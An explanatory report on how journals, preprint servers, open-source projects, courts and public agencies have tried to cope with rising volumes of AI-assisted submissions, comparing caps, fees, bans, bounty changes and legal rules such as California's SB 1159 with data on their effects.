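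Many open-source projects already hold people responsible for what their AI tools do. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied the rules of 67 projects and communities. Of these, 40 mainly allowed AI assistance on conditions such as disclosure and human accountability, while 14 mainly tried to keep it out. One project, CloudNativePG, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. Such a rule is easier to enforce against someone who can't come back under another name.

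A cap works only if the receiver counts each agent's submissions against its owner's allowance. Under a cap of three, a person with 50 agents can then send three items in total. If each agent had its own allowance, the same person could send 150, and could create more agents to send more.

Even when the receiver counts correctly, agents may lead many more people to use their allowance. If 1% of the city's 200,000 adults write to the office in a month, a cap of one letter each allows 2,000 letters. If agents make writing so easy that 10% do it, 20,000 letters arrive without anyone breaking a rule. A receiver could forbid agents, but Adler and colleagues point out that it would have trouble noticing when someone verified themselves and then handed over the account. Activity at all hours might be one sign.

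### A thousand contributors with one item each

Software projects provide some evidence of how much a perfect identity check could achieve. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that maintainers had labelled as AI "slop". They found 1,786 such requests in 76 projects, submitted by 1,074 accounts. The median account submitted one and the busiest submitted 52.

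Suppose that each account belonged to a different person and that every project had accepted only one of these requests from each of them over the whole two years of the study. From the average number of accounts per project, about 1,200 of the 1,786 requests would still have arrived, a reduction of about a third. The result varies by project:

| Project | Slop requests | Accounts | Reduction with one request per account |
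|---|---|---|---|
| transformers, a library of AI models | 454 | 298 | 34% |
| click, a tool for building command-line programs | 291 | 256 | 12% |

Such a strict cap would be unworkable because it would also stop regular contributors after their first request. A looser cap would have reduced the slop by less. The study leaves out requests that maintainers closed without using one of the labels, and it counts accounts rather than people. If a few people were behind many of the accounts, a personhood credential would have helped more than these figures suggest. But if most of the 256 accounts at click belonged to different people, the project could have verified them all and still received at least one bad request from each.

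## What happened when journals and software projects set limits

From late 2025, several institutions that used to consider almost anything they received began to set limits, and some have published figures from before and after. The busiest is arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers before peer review. About 300 volunteer moderators check that each paper meets minimum standards (Cutts, 2026, *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*).

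### Newcomers and careless authors

arXiv tried narrower rules before it capped everyone's submissions. On 31 October 2025 it stopped posting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. On 21 January 2026 it changed the rule for newcomers. An email address at a university or research institute had been enough to start submitting, but first-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) explains.

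arXiv had good reason to start with newcomers, because its founder, Paul Ginsparg, attributed the 2025 surge mainly to new submitters, according to Singh (2025). But an endorsement is a single check at the start and doesn't limit what the author submits afterwards.

In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI output that they plainly haven't checked. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a model-generated note to fill in the real numbers. An algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. After the ban, arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from the author, typically until it has received three such papers.

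arXiv's ban normally applies to every co-author. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* (2026) objected that this is harsh when one of dozens of authors added a false reference, and that nobody gets a ban for illogical arguments or poor evidence. arXiv expects teams with thousands of members to find and punish the person responsible. Research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

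A ban on unchecked output also does little about volume. Someone who checks every reference can submit fifty papers with little substance without breaking the rule. Better models will probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so unchecked output will be harder to detect. Sigurðsson says screening tools don't stay useful for long because models change and authors react to what arXiv does.

### Two papers a month

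On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped each submitter at two submissions per calendar month, in every subject. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation. Moderators could already restrict people who sent far more papers than one person could normally write, but AI has made it unclear how many that is.

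Rejected papers count towards the cap, because moderators have to spend time on them too. According to The Insider (2026), a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. A 2024 rule also limits each person to three papers under consideration at once.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 17,271 | OpenAI released ChatGPT that month |
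| September 2024 | 20,569 | |
| September 2025 | About 26,000 | |
| March 2026 | More than 30,000 | Newcomers had needed an endorsement since January |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | arXiv had announced one-year bans in May |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | The cap took effect on 1 October |

The October figure, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), was a record. The total could rise under the cap because most authors submitted far fewer papers than it allowed. The cap of two papers a month allows sixteen in eight months, but *The Generative AI Gold Rush* found that fewer than 4% of active authors in mathematics had submitted even five in that time.

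The cap can only remove submissions beyond each person's second in a month. If submitter i would otherwise have sent nᵢ papers, the largest possible reduction is

the sum, over all submitters, of (nᵢ − 2) wherever nᵢ is greater than 2

arXiv could work this out from its own records for September. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people each sent six papers that month and everyone else sent one or two. The cap would then remove at most 4,000 papers, or about 10% of the total. Submissions grew by an average of about 3.7% a month in the year to September, so at that rate growth would make up for the loss in three months.

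Those 4,000 papers might still arrive, because co-authors can take turns uploading them. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the announcement that large collaborations would get round the limit this way. This isn't cheating if the team is genuine, since the rule doesn't limit how many papers a person may co-write.

Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived in October without the cap. October's total was 4.4% above September's, close to the average monthly growth of the previous year, which would suggest the cap had little effect if September had been a typical month. However, September's total was 40% above the average for the first eight months, which was about 28,800, based on the 270,685 submissions from January to September reported in Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026). If submissions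 were about to jump again, holding the rise to 4.4% would be a success. A rush to beat the cap does not explain September's total, because arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect.

Total submissions may also be the wrong measure of success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a "relatively small proportion of authors" send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can leave other people's papers waiting for days or weeks. If the cap removes a few thousand of the worst papers, the queue could get shorter even while the total keeps rising. Waiting times or the number of support requests (almost 9,000 in September) would show this better than the number of submissions.

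Avasthi (2026) objects to the reasoning behind the cap. Avasthi argues that a researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days, but arXiv has made the pace at which science enters the record depend on how much time its volunteers have. The October total suggests that this overstates the effect on science as a whole, since a cap on each person doesn't cap the total. But the objection is right for an unusually fast researcher working alone, whose third paper of the month has to wait however good it is.

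### Three papers a year

The Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory, or JPART (2026), received 45 to 50 papers a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. Since 1 July 2026 it has counted each paper against every listed author's limit, so co-authors can't get around the limit by taking turns as the submitting author. From January 2027 nobody may submit more than three papers in a calendar year, or more than two if an editor rejects both without sending them to reviewers. Both limits are one paper higher for the rest of 2026.

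Four people who write everything together could upload 96 papers a year to arXiv but submit only three to JPART. The journal plans to look at submissions, rejections and authors' behaviour before deciding in June 2027 whether to keep the cap.

JPART's lower limit depends on desk rejections, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it for review. Evidence from another journal suggests that this is a sensible way to single out careless AI use. A study of submissions and peer reviews at *Organization Science* since the release of ChatGPT found that the journal received 42% more papers and that editors often desk-rejected those with heavy AI use. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that the writing also got worse. The researchers concluded that AI and the pressure to publish were leading to "more rather than better research".

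A journal with JPART's rule would limit people who submit such papers to two attempts, without having to prove that AI wrote anything. But editors may be reacting partly to prose that sounds like AI, and any measure of AI use based on the text has the same errors as AI detectors. An author with a good idea and an AI-assisted style could then lose a place unfairly.

Submissions are also rising quickly at journals without a cap, so the effect of a cap has to be judged against that growth. Submissions through ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to receive papers, rose by 33% in early 2026. 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026) reports that *Nature* expects the most popular preprint servers to post more than 900,000 papers in 2026, 25% more than in 2025, though some papers appear on several servers. Suppose a journal introduces a cap and still receives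 100 papers a month a year later, while similar journals have gone from 100 to 133. Its submissions haven't fallen, but they are a quarter lower than if they had grown at the same rate as the others'. This comparison would overstate the cap's effect if the missing papers had gone to those other journals.

### Publicity, fees and compulsory reviewing

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition. It also publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names, so colleagues can see who submitted many papers and which papers were later rejected. One author of each paper must explain it in a video. The programme committee wanted to discourage people from using AI to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

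The conference received 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 before. A limit of five probably affected few people, and the video takes an honest author an hour or two for a paper that might matter a great deal to their career. As with arXiv, there might have been even more papers without the rules. But outsiders can check this case much more easily, because anyone can use the public list to count how many authors reached five. If hardly anyone did, the growth came from more people submitting or from people submitting two or three papers instead of one, and a lower cap would be the obvious thing to try.

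The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) also sets a quota for submissions. *California Management Review* introduced a fee after caps had proved insufficient. The formal comparison of caps and fees would lead us to expect this where most authors are below the cap, because a fee applies even to an author's first paper. But one journal's decision doesn't show how much a fee reduces submissions, or how many of the papers it deters were worth reading.

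ACL Rolling Review organises peer review for conferences on language technology. Its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) requires all authors to register as reviewers or as area chairs, who oversee reviewers. If any author doesn't register, ACL Rolling Review rejects the paper without review. Reviewers who don't submit their reviews on time may lose access to the reviews of their own papers.

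This is the only one of these rules that increases review capacity. When 1,000 more people submit papers, the organisers gain up to 1,000 more reviewers. But somebody with ten papers registers as a reviewer only once, so capacity won't keep up with growth in papers per person unless the organisers give prolific authors more reviews to do. The organisers also have to accept reviews from people who would rather not write them and who may ask a chatbot to do it.

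### How curl stopped paying for bug reports

curl is a free program that other software uses to transfer data. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, perhaps 30 billion installations in all, so a security flaw could affect a vast number of people. A small team led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, checks the reports of possible flaws. For years the project paid a reward, or bounty, of between $500 and $10,000 for each real one, depending on its severity.

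Finding a flaw used to take skill and time, and about one report in six was real. By early 2026, one in 20 or 30 was real, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). People were asking chatbots to find security problems and forwarding whatever came back. One report from May 2025 described an attack in convincing detail and included a record of a debugging session. The supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg admits he wasted far too much time on it.

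Stenberg tried several milder remedies first. A form that made people declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming reporters helped a little. Nearly every report claimed the highest severity, so Stenberg suspected people were after the $10,000 reward, and curl stopped paying for reports from 1 February 2026.

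Three days later Stenberg wrote that, on early data, ending the bounty might not make much difference. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he reported that by April junk was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were real vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, and many more of the others identified ordinary bugs. But the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, when reports had already been arriving at more than double the rate of earlier years.

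*The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by late May curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a project record, with half the release cycle still to go. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

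### Money or better models

Ending the payments probably explains part of the drop in junk. People who wanted $10,000 for a minute's work no longer had a reason to write, while people who cared about security or their reputations still did.

However, better AI models and tools arrived at about the same time. A careless person who asked a chatbot for a security flaw in 2025 was likely to get an invented one, but by spring 2026 might get a real bug with a working demonstration. Stenberg asked other projects whether they had also seen a rise in good reports, and people from 27 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. He calls the poll unscientific, and projects without such a rise had less reason to answer. Still, it is unlikely that all 27 stopped paying bounties in the same few weeks, or that most had been paying them at all, so ending bounties probably doesn't explain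 the rise across these projects. A project that had never offered a bounty had also told Stenberg of a 600% rise in bad reports, so money can't have been the only motive for those.

A third change makes curl's record even harder to interpret. The project moved its reporting from HackerOne, a website that runs bounty programmes, to GitHub, and then moved it back in March. Stenberg says the improvement began when it moved back. Some careless reporters may have lost track of where to send reports.

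A fairer test would compare projects that stopped paying bounties at different times. Ending the bounty would be the likely cause if junk reports fell at each project soon after its own payments ended, but not at similar projects that still paid. If junk reports fell everywhere in March 2026, the likely cause would be a change in the models.

A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested keeping the bounty but charging $10 for each report and paying back $20 if the flaw is real. Before any bounty, a reporter who expects to be right with probability p would gain 20p − 10 dollars on average, and so would come out ahead only if p is above one half. About 15.5% of curl's reports describe real vulnerabilities, so the average reporter would lose almost $7 per report. The charge would deter guesswork, but it could also deter much of the good work that curl now receives, including useful reports of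 bugs that aren't security flaws.

### Google's pause

Google had the opposite experience to curl's in the same year. Since 2022 it had paid outsiders to find flaws in the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in those products (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

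Google was still struggling with invalid reports about six months after curl's had nearly vanished, although people reporting to Google could use even better models. Google had kept paying for reports after curl stopped. This is some evidence that the money mattered, since better models alone did not solve Google's problem.

However, the two descriptions may differ less than they seem to. About 84% of the reports to curl still weren't vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't call them slop, because many describe a genuine bug or repeat one that someone had already found. A bounty programme that pays only for new vulnerabilities might well count all of these, and so the vast majority of its reports, as invalid. Google hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

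Google asks researchers to use its other reward programmes in the meantime, including one that pays for improvements to the security of its open-source projects. That programme rewards repairing a flaw as well as finding it. Writing a repair takes the reporter more effort but saves maintainers some, although they still have to check it. Stenberg has found AI-written repairs poor, so maintainers could receive many bad patches instead of bad reports.

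### When the reports are good

curl's problem in 2025 was one that a filter could in principle have solved. Its problem in 2026 is much harder. The table compares equal periods in the two years, using curl's approximate shares and the doubling of volume. The hours are invented: one to dismiss a report and ten to deal with a real vulnerability.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
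| Real vulnerabilities | 4 | 31 |
| Hours on real vulnerabilities | 40 | 310 |
| Hours on everything else | 96 | 169 |
| Total hours | 136 | 479 |
| Share of hours a perfect filter would save | 71% | 35% |

A perfect filter would have left the team with 40 hours of work in 2025. In 2026 it would leave 310 hours, more than twice the time the team spent on everything in 2025. It would also discard reports of ordinary bugs, which the project wants to receive.

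Real vulnerabilities take longer to handle because, after confirming one, the team has to assess how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code, and publish an explanation for users. Because AI has improved, teams receive more of these reports, and each is now hundreds of lines long.

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI, so a filter that rejected AI-assisted reports would have rejected them all. Some people urge him to ignore such reports on principle. He replies that a real flaw leaves users exposed no matter who found it, and that the project owes its paying customers secure releases. Attackers can also use the same tools to find the same flaws.

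The curl project also cannot yet leave the sorting to a model. In May 2026 it received an analysis of its code by Anthropic's Mythos, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, the security team concluded that one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Three were features already described in the documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg finds that AI tools, like people, are bad at judging when a bug is a vulnerability, and a filter would have to make that judgement.

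A cap on reports per person would hardly be better. If someone has used up an allowance of two reports and then finds a serious flaw, curl's users need the third report more than the team needs a break. A journal can make a good paper wait until next month because the delay does little harm. Curl needs more people to do the work, and Stenberg has asked the companies that build curl into their products to pay for them, though he doesn't expect many to do so.

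### Who pays for each rule

Each of these rules shifts some of the burden created by the volume of AI output from the people who read it to other people, who are not always the ones who produced it.

| Rule | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Endorsement of newcomers (arXiv) | Newcomers who know nobody in the field, and authors who have to judge strangers |
| One-year ban (arXiv) | Careless authors, and co-authors who trusted them |
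| Cap that counts the uploader (arXiv) | Prolific people who work alone |
| Cap that counts every author (JPART) | People who work in many teams, and their co-authors |
| Public submissions and a video (STOC) | Authors whose failures become visible, or who are uncomfortable on camera |
| Fee (*California Management Review*) | Authors without grants |
| Compulsory reviewing (ACL Rolling Review) | All authors, in time |
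| End of payments (curl) | Careful researchers who earned money from their reports |
| Pause (Google) | The same researchers, and users if flaws go unreported |
| No limit | Volunteers, and everyone whose work is waiting in the queue |

Some of these limits can hold back people who write few papers. A doctoral student may write one paper in a year, with a supervisor whose name is already on three others. Under JPART's rule, the student must either wait until January to submit the paper there or leave off the supervisor's name. arXiv's rule would let the student upload it at once.

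Most of these losses don't appear in the before-and-after figures, which count only submissions. The figures leave out the newcomer who never found an endorser and the researcher who didn't report a real flaw because nobody was paying. arXiv could estimate part of the loss by asking authors who reach the cap what they did with their next paper. If most of those papers appear in good journals a few months later, the cap has mainly delayed useful work, but if the authors never do anything with them, the moderators have probably missed very little.

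## Courts and public agencies that cannot freely turn people away

arXiv can make an author wait until next month to post a third paper, and curl could simply stop paying for bug reports. A court can't normally tell someone who has already brought two cases this year to come back in January. People often have a legal right to sue, claim a benefit, comment on a proposed rule or get an answer to a request for records, so public bodies have fewer ways than journals to limit what they receive.

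### What agencies and courts owe people

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal and let anyone comment on it. The agency must consider the relevant comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection. The agency doesn't have to follow the majority. It can answer the same argument from ten thousand people with one reply, but it must address a serious error even if only one person points it out.

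The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) lists similar duties in California. State agencies must give interested people a chance to comment, and local bodies must let the public speak at regular meetings. An agency that receives a request for records has ten days to decide whether it holds any that it must disclose. Naito argues that a right to submit something is not a right to have it processed immediately. This argument may justify a queue at a patent office, but not at a records office with a ten-day deadline.

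Most of the exceptions concern people who abuse the system repeatedly. A California court can declare someone a vexatious litigant if, for example, they have lost at least five cases in seven years without a lawyer. A judge can then bar them from filing new cases without permission. The UK's Freedom of Information Act lets a public body refuse a vexatious request, or one that largely repeats a recent request from the same person.

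Courts are using these powers more often. According to Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, by late 2026 California had added more than twice as many people to its list of vexatious litigants that year as in 2022, and Texas nearly three times as many. But these rules restrict only repeat filers, so they would not reduce the load from 10,000 people who each file once.

### Two ways to fake a public consultation

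In 2017, the FCC consulted the public on its plan to repeal the net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. According to Arbel (2021), the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake.

One college student in California apparently used software to submit about 7.7 million of the fake comments under made-up names, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

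Another 8.5 million comments came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry, which hired marketing companies called lead generators that were supposed to offer people prizes and collect their support. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) reports that six companies broke the law and impersonated millions of Americans, and that Congress received half a million fake letters. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021).

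The lead generators received more than $4 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. GPT-6 Luna could now write a different letter for each name at a small fraction of a cent per letter. But AI would not supply the names of real people, and an official could still discover the fraud by checking with them.

### Five replies from 172 people

Officials in Southern California tried such a check. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules meant to move households from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten.

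A public affairs consultant had hired CiviClick, a company that advertised an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that several of the messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, and that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

Staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. The district rightly called this inconclusive, because nobody knows whether the other 167 consented. People who had never heard of the campaign may have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they took the district's email for a scam.

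AI's part in the campaign is also unproven. CiviClick's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that AI did not write the letters, although the company offers AI tools and uses them in other campaigns. He suggested the three people might have forgotten, since almost a year had passed. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) also quotes him saying that CiviClick approached more than half a million people. If so, only about 4% of them had to agree for the campaign to produce 20,000 genuine messages.

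Insiders at the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions other pressures on the board. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. The consultant said almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules.

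In a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent the comments under their names. State lawmakers asked California's Attorney General to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the Southern California rules.

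### A cap without a number

California responded with SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text. Under the law, AI systems do not count as "persons" or "members of the public" who may comment, request records or take part in meetings. People may still use AI to help them if they take part about as much and as often as an ordinary person would. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency.

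The condition on ordinary participation is in effect a cap with no fixed number. It could apply to a person whose AI agent sends 1,000 requests for records, but not to 10,000 residents who each send three letters about a library.

The ban on pretending covers only people who use AI to do it. If CiviClick's account is true, the ban would not have covered the air-quality campaign, even if some of the named people had never agreed. It would not have covered the lead generators of 2017 either, although other laws on fraud and impersonation might have.

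Agencies may check for AI with tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that law covers audio, images and video, so the tools may not help with written comments.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that an official could dismiss an unwelcome request by declaring that an AI had sent it, and that people would have to give up their privacy to prove otherwise. At local meetings in California, people may comment under an alias. The groups also pointed out that a journalist might have good reason to send the same request to hundreds of agencies. After these objections, lawmakers added the protection for people who use AI, but they left agencies and courts to decide what counts as ordinary participation.

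### Suing without a lawyer

Most of the new volume in court seems to come from many people who each file one or two cases. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. About 11% of cases from 2005 to 2022 involved someone without a lawyer, and the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides did not fall.

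Shah and Levy ran the AI detector Pangram on 200 complaints, the documents that start a case, from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and too few by people without lawyers, so 18% is not an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI.

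Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used a different method on 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, mostly about civil rights and various federal statutes. Each complaint received a score for three features that are common in AI writing:

- sentences of similar length
- words that AI models use unusually often
- a varied vocabulary.

Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints with high scores from the share of newer ones. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points.

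That is smaller than the growth in filings. Federal cases brought by people without lawyers rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter before ChatGPT to 6,423 afterwards, and the increase makes up about 35% of the later cases. If the 13.9-point figure is roughly right for all cases, complaints visibly written by AI can't account for all of the growth. But AI may also have told people that they had a case or helped them fill in a form, which neither method would detect.

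### AI or hard times

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy neglect other causes. Household debt and missed payments have risen since 2021, and people in financial trouble can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the federal government also cut back the agencies that used to sue companies on the public's behalf, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

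Judging by Shah and Levy's figures, debt is a poor explanation for the rise in federal courts, though it may matter more in state courts, which hear most debt cases. If debt were the main cause, more defendants should have appeared without lawyers, but the yearly number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896, while the number in which only the plaintiff had none almost doubled. Weaker federal enforcement fits the figures better because it would produce more plaintiffs. It could explain part of the jump in 2025 but not the earlier growth.

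Another objection in the response is that AI detectors may not work on legal documents. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that false positives did not produce the trend. If Pangram missed AI text that people had edited, the true share was higher.

Both studies describe a pattern without claiming to prove its cause. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes an official of the National Center for State Courts who says no analysis has shown that people would not have filed without AI. The official also notes that filings by people without lawyers rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, after the last financial crisis. The recent rise is much larger. Courts could learn more by asking a random sample of new plaintiffs how they prepared their cases and what they would have done without AI.

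### More settlements and more dismissals

AI may have made it possible for some people to sue at all. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of the complaints with signs of AI came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the other complaints. Rules against vexatious litigants, who sue repeatedly, would therefore affect few of the people filing complaints with AI.

Many of these people lost quickly. Judges dismissed 61% of the finished cases with signs of AI and 54% of the others. The complaints with signs of AI cited more law but did no better when a case reached a judgment. AI may have attracted people with weaker cases, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't mean that it harmed anybody's chances.

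The totals look better for the new litigants. Shah and Levy report that, among cases without a lawyer that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before ChatGPT to more than 900 by mid-2025, so hundreds more people each quarter probably got something from the other side. Dismissals by judges also rose, from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500. Cohen-Sasson adds that a person who loses has at least had a chance to be heard.

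Courts have to deal with both kinds of case. By mid-2025, cases involving people without lawyers produced 158% more docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, because there were more of these cases and each had an average of 23.3 entries, up from 16.9. Entries per case also rose by 23% where both sides had lawyers. Cases were not taking longer to finish, so the courts were coping, though perhaps by spending less time on each document. A judge in Washington state told Law360 that people who used to file one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes.

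Dismissing weak cases faster may only shift the work to appeals. In Australia's Federal Court, many of the additional filings are appeals by people who had already lost in a lower court or tribunal, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*.

Caseloads have grown even faster in Germany's social courts, where people can challenge decisions about benefits without a lawyer. Mixnews.lv, relaying the newspaper BILD, reports that disputes over benefits in Baden-Württemberg rose by 80% in a year. One judge received a claim of 4,500 pages. The reports do not show how many of the claims were justified. A chatbot does some good when it helps someone challenge a wrongful refusal of benefits, even though the court has more work.

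Planning offices may face a similar mixture. A British service called Objector searches planning applications for grounds on which a neighbour could object, ranks them by strength and writes the objection letter. Even if all these objections were relevant and honest, a council could take months to answer them.

### What each control costs the public

| Control | Volume harm it reduces | Right it burdens |
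|---|---|---|
| Permission to file, for vexatious litigants | One person who files many weak cases | That person's access to court, even with a good case |
| Asking named people to confirm | One sender who uses many names | Anonymous comment |
| Cap per person | One sender; many senders only if the cap is very low | Access for anyone entitled to more than the cap |
| Fee with waivers | All forms, including good items | Access for people just above the limit for a waiver |
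| Page limits | None, but each item takes less time | The chance to explain a complicated case |
| Weighing arguments | Mass comments, real or fake | None in most consultations, which are not votes |
| Sorting with AI | Large numbers of similar items | Consideration by a person |
| More staff | All forms | None, but taxpayers pay |

A public body can cap applications, much as a journal can, when nobody has a right to what it gives out. Nobody is entitled to a research grant, for example, and since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead investigator. It set the limit after some researchers submitted very large numbers, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. The agency expected the limit to affect few investigators, so, like arXiv's cap, the limit would do little about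 growth in the number of applicants.

### A $405 fee that did not stop the growth

Starting a civil case in a US federal court costs $405, about twice the typical fee in a state court. People who declare that they can't afford the fee can ask for a waiver. If AI-assisted filing came mostly from people taking advantage of free access, cases with waivers should have grown fastest.

Instead, the share of cases with a waiver among those brought by people without lawyers fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. Combining these shares with the quarterly averages gives the following approximate numbers.

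| Cases per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a waiver | 1,760 | 2,310 | 31% |
| Without a waiver | 2,400 | 4,120 | 72% |

About three quarters of the growth therefore came from people without a waiver. A lawyer may charge thousands of dollars to bring a case, so the $405 fee is small compared with what someone saves if they can now file without one. A higher fee would probably reduce filings, but it would first deter poor people who don't qualify for a waiver, not necessarily people with weak cases.

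Patent offices also charge fees, but a charge for extra claims, like the European Patent Office's, deters only applications with many claims. Someone who files a thousand short applications pays nothing extra, so the office would have to rely on its basic fee. The charge would therefore do little about a surge like the one in Japan, where the patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito cites trade press that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A cap per applicant might work well if a few companies filed the 50,000 or so additional applications, but not if thousands of inventors did.

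Germany's justice ministry is considering rules on the length and format of court documents. Such rules could help with a 4,500-page claim, but a complicated case may need more pages than a simple one, and AI can easily shorten a document to fit a limit.

Shorter deadlines could backfire. In February 2026 the US Forest Service proposed to cut the time for comments and objections on some projects from 30 days to 10, and to limit the length of some objections. *Only You Can Prevent Forest Mismanagement*, from the California Attorney General's Office, objects that the changes would undermine public participation. Someone with a chatbot can write an objection in minutes, so a ten-day deadline would mainly exclude people who write their own or who hear about the project late.

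### One important letter among 30,000

When the public is giving its opinion, an agency can respond to the arguments and ignore the number of messages. If the air district's board had done this, 20,000 emails making the same few points would have had little more effect than one, whoever wrote them, and the campaign would have gained almost nothing by using fake names.

However, elected officials also want to know how many people care. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, said that the effort of commenting used to show what mattered to the public. An opinion poll would now measure this better. A random sample of 1,000 residents would estimate the share of all residents who support a proposal to within about three percentage points, and sending more emails would not change the result.

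Someone still has to find the arguments. The council that received 30,000 letters about a library could read a random sample of 1,000 in 167 hours. It would almost certainly find any argument made in one letter out of a hundred. But if only one resident pointed out that the plan used the wrong population figures, the council would have a one in 30 chance of reading that letter. In US rulemaking, an agency could be required to answer such a comment.

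AI could help by grouping the letters. Suppose it sorted 29,000 of them into 40 groups and found 1,000 that fitted none. Staff who read ten from each group and all the unusual ones would read 1,400 letters in 233 hours, well within the 833 hours they have. They would also need to check a random sample of the rest, because a resident whose letter went into the wrong group would never find out. A hostile sender could make the method much less useful by having a model invent a different argument for every letter.

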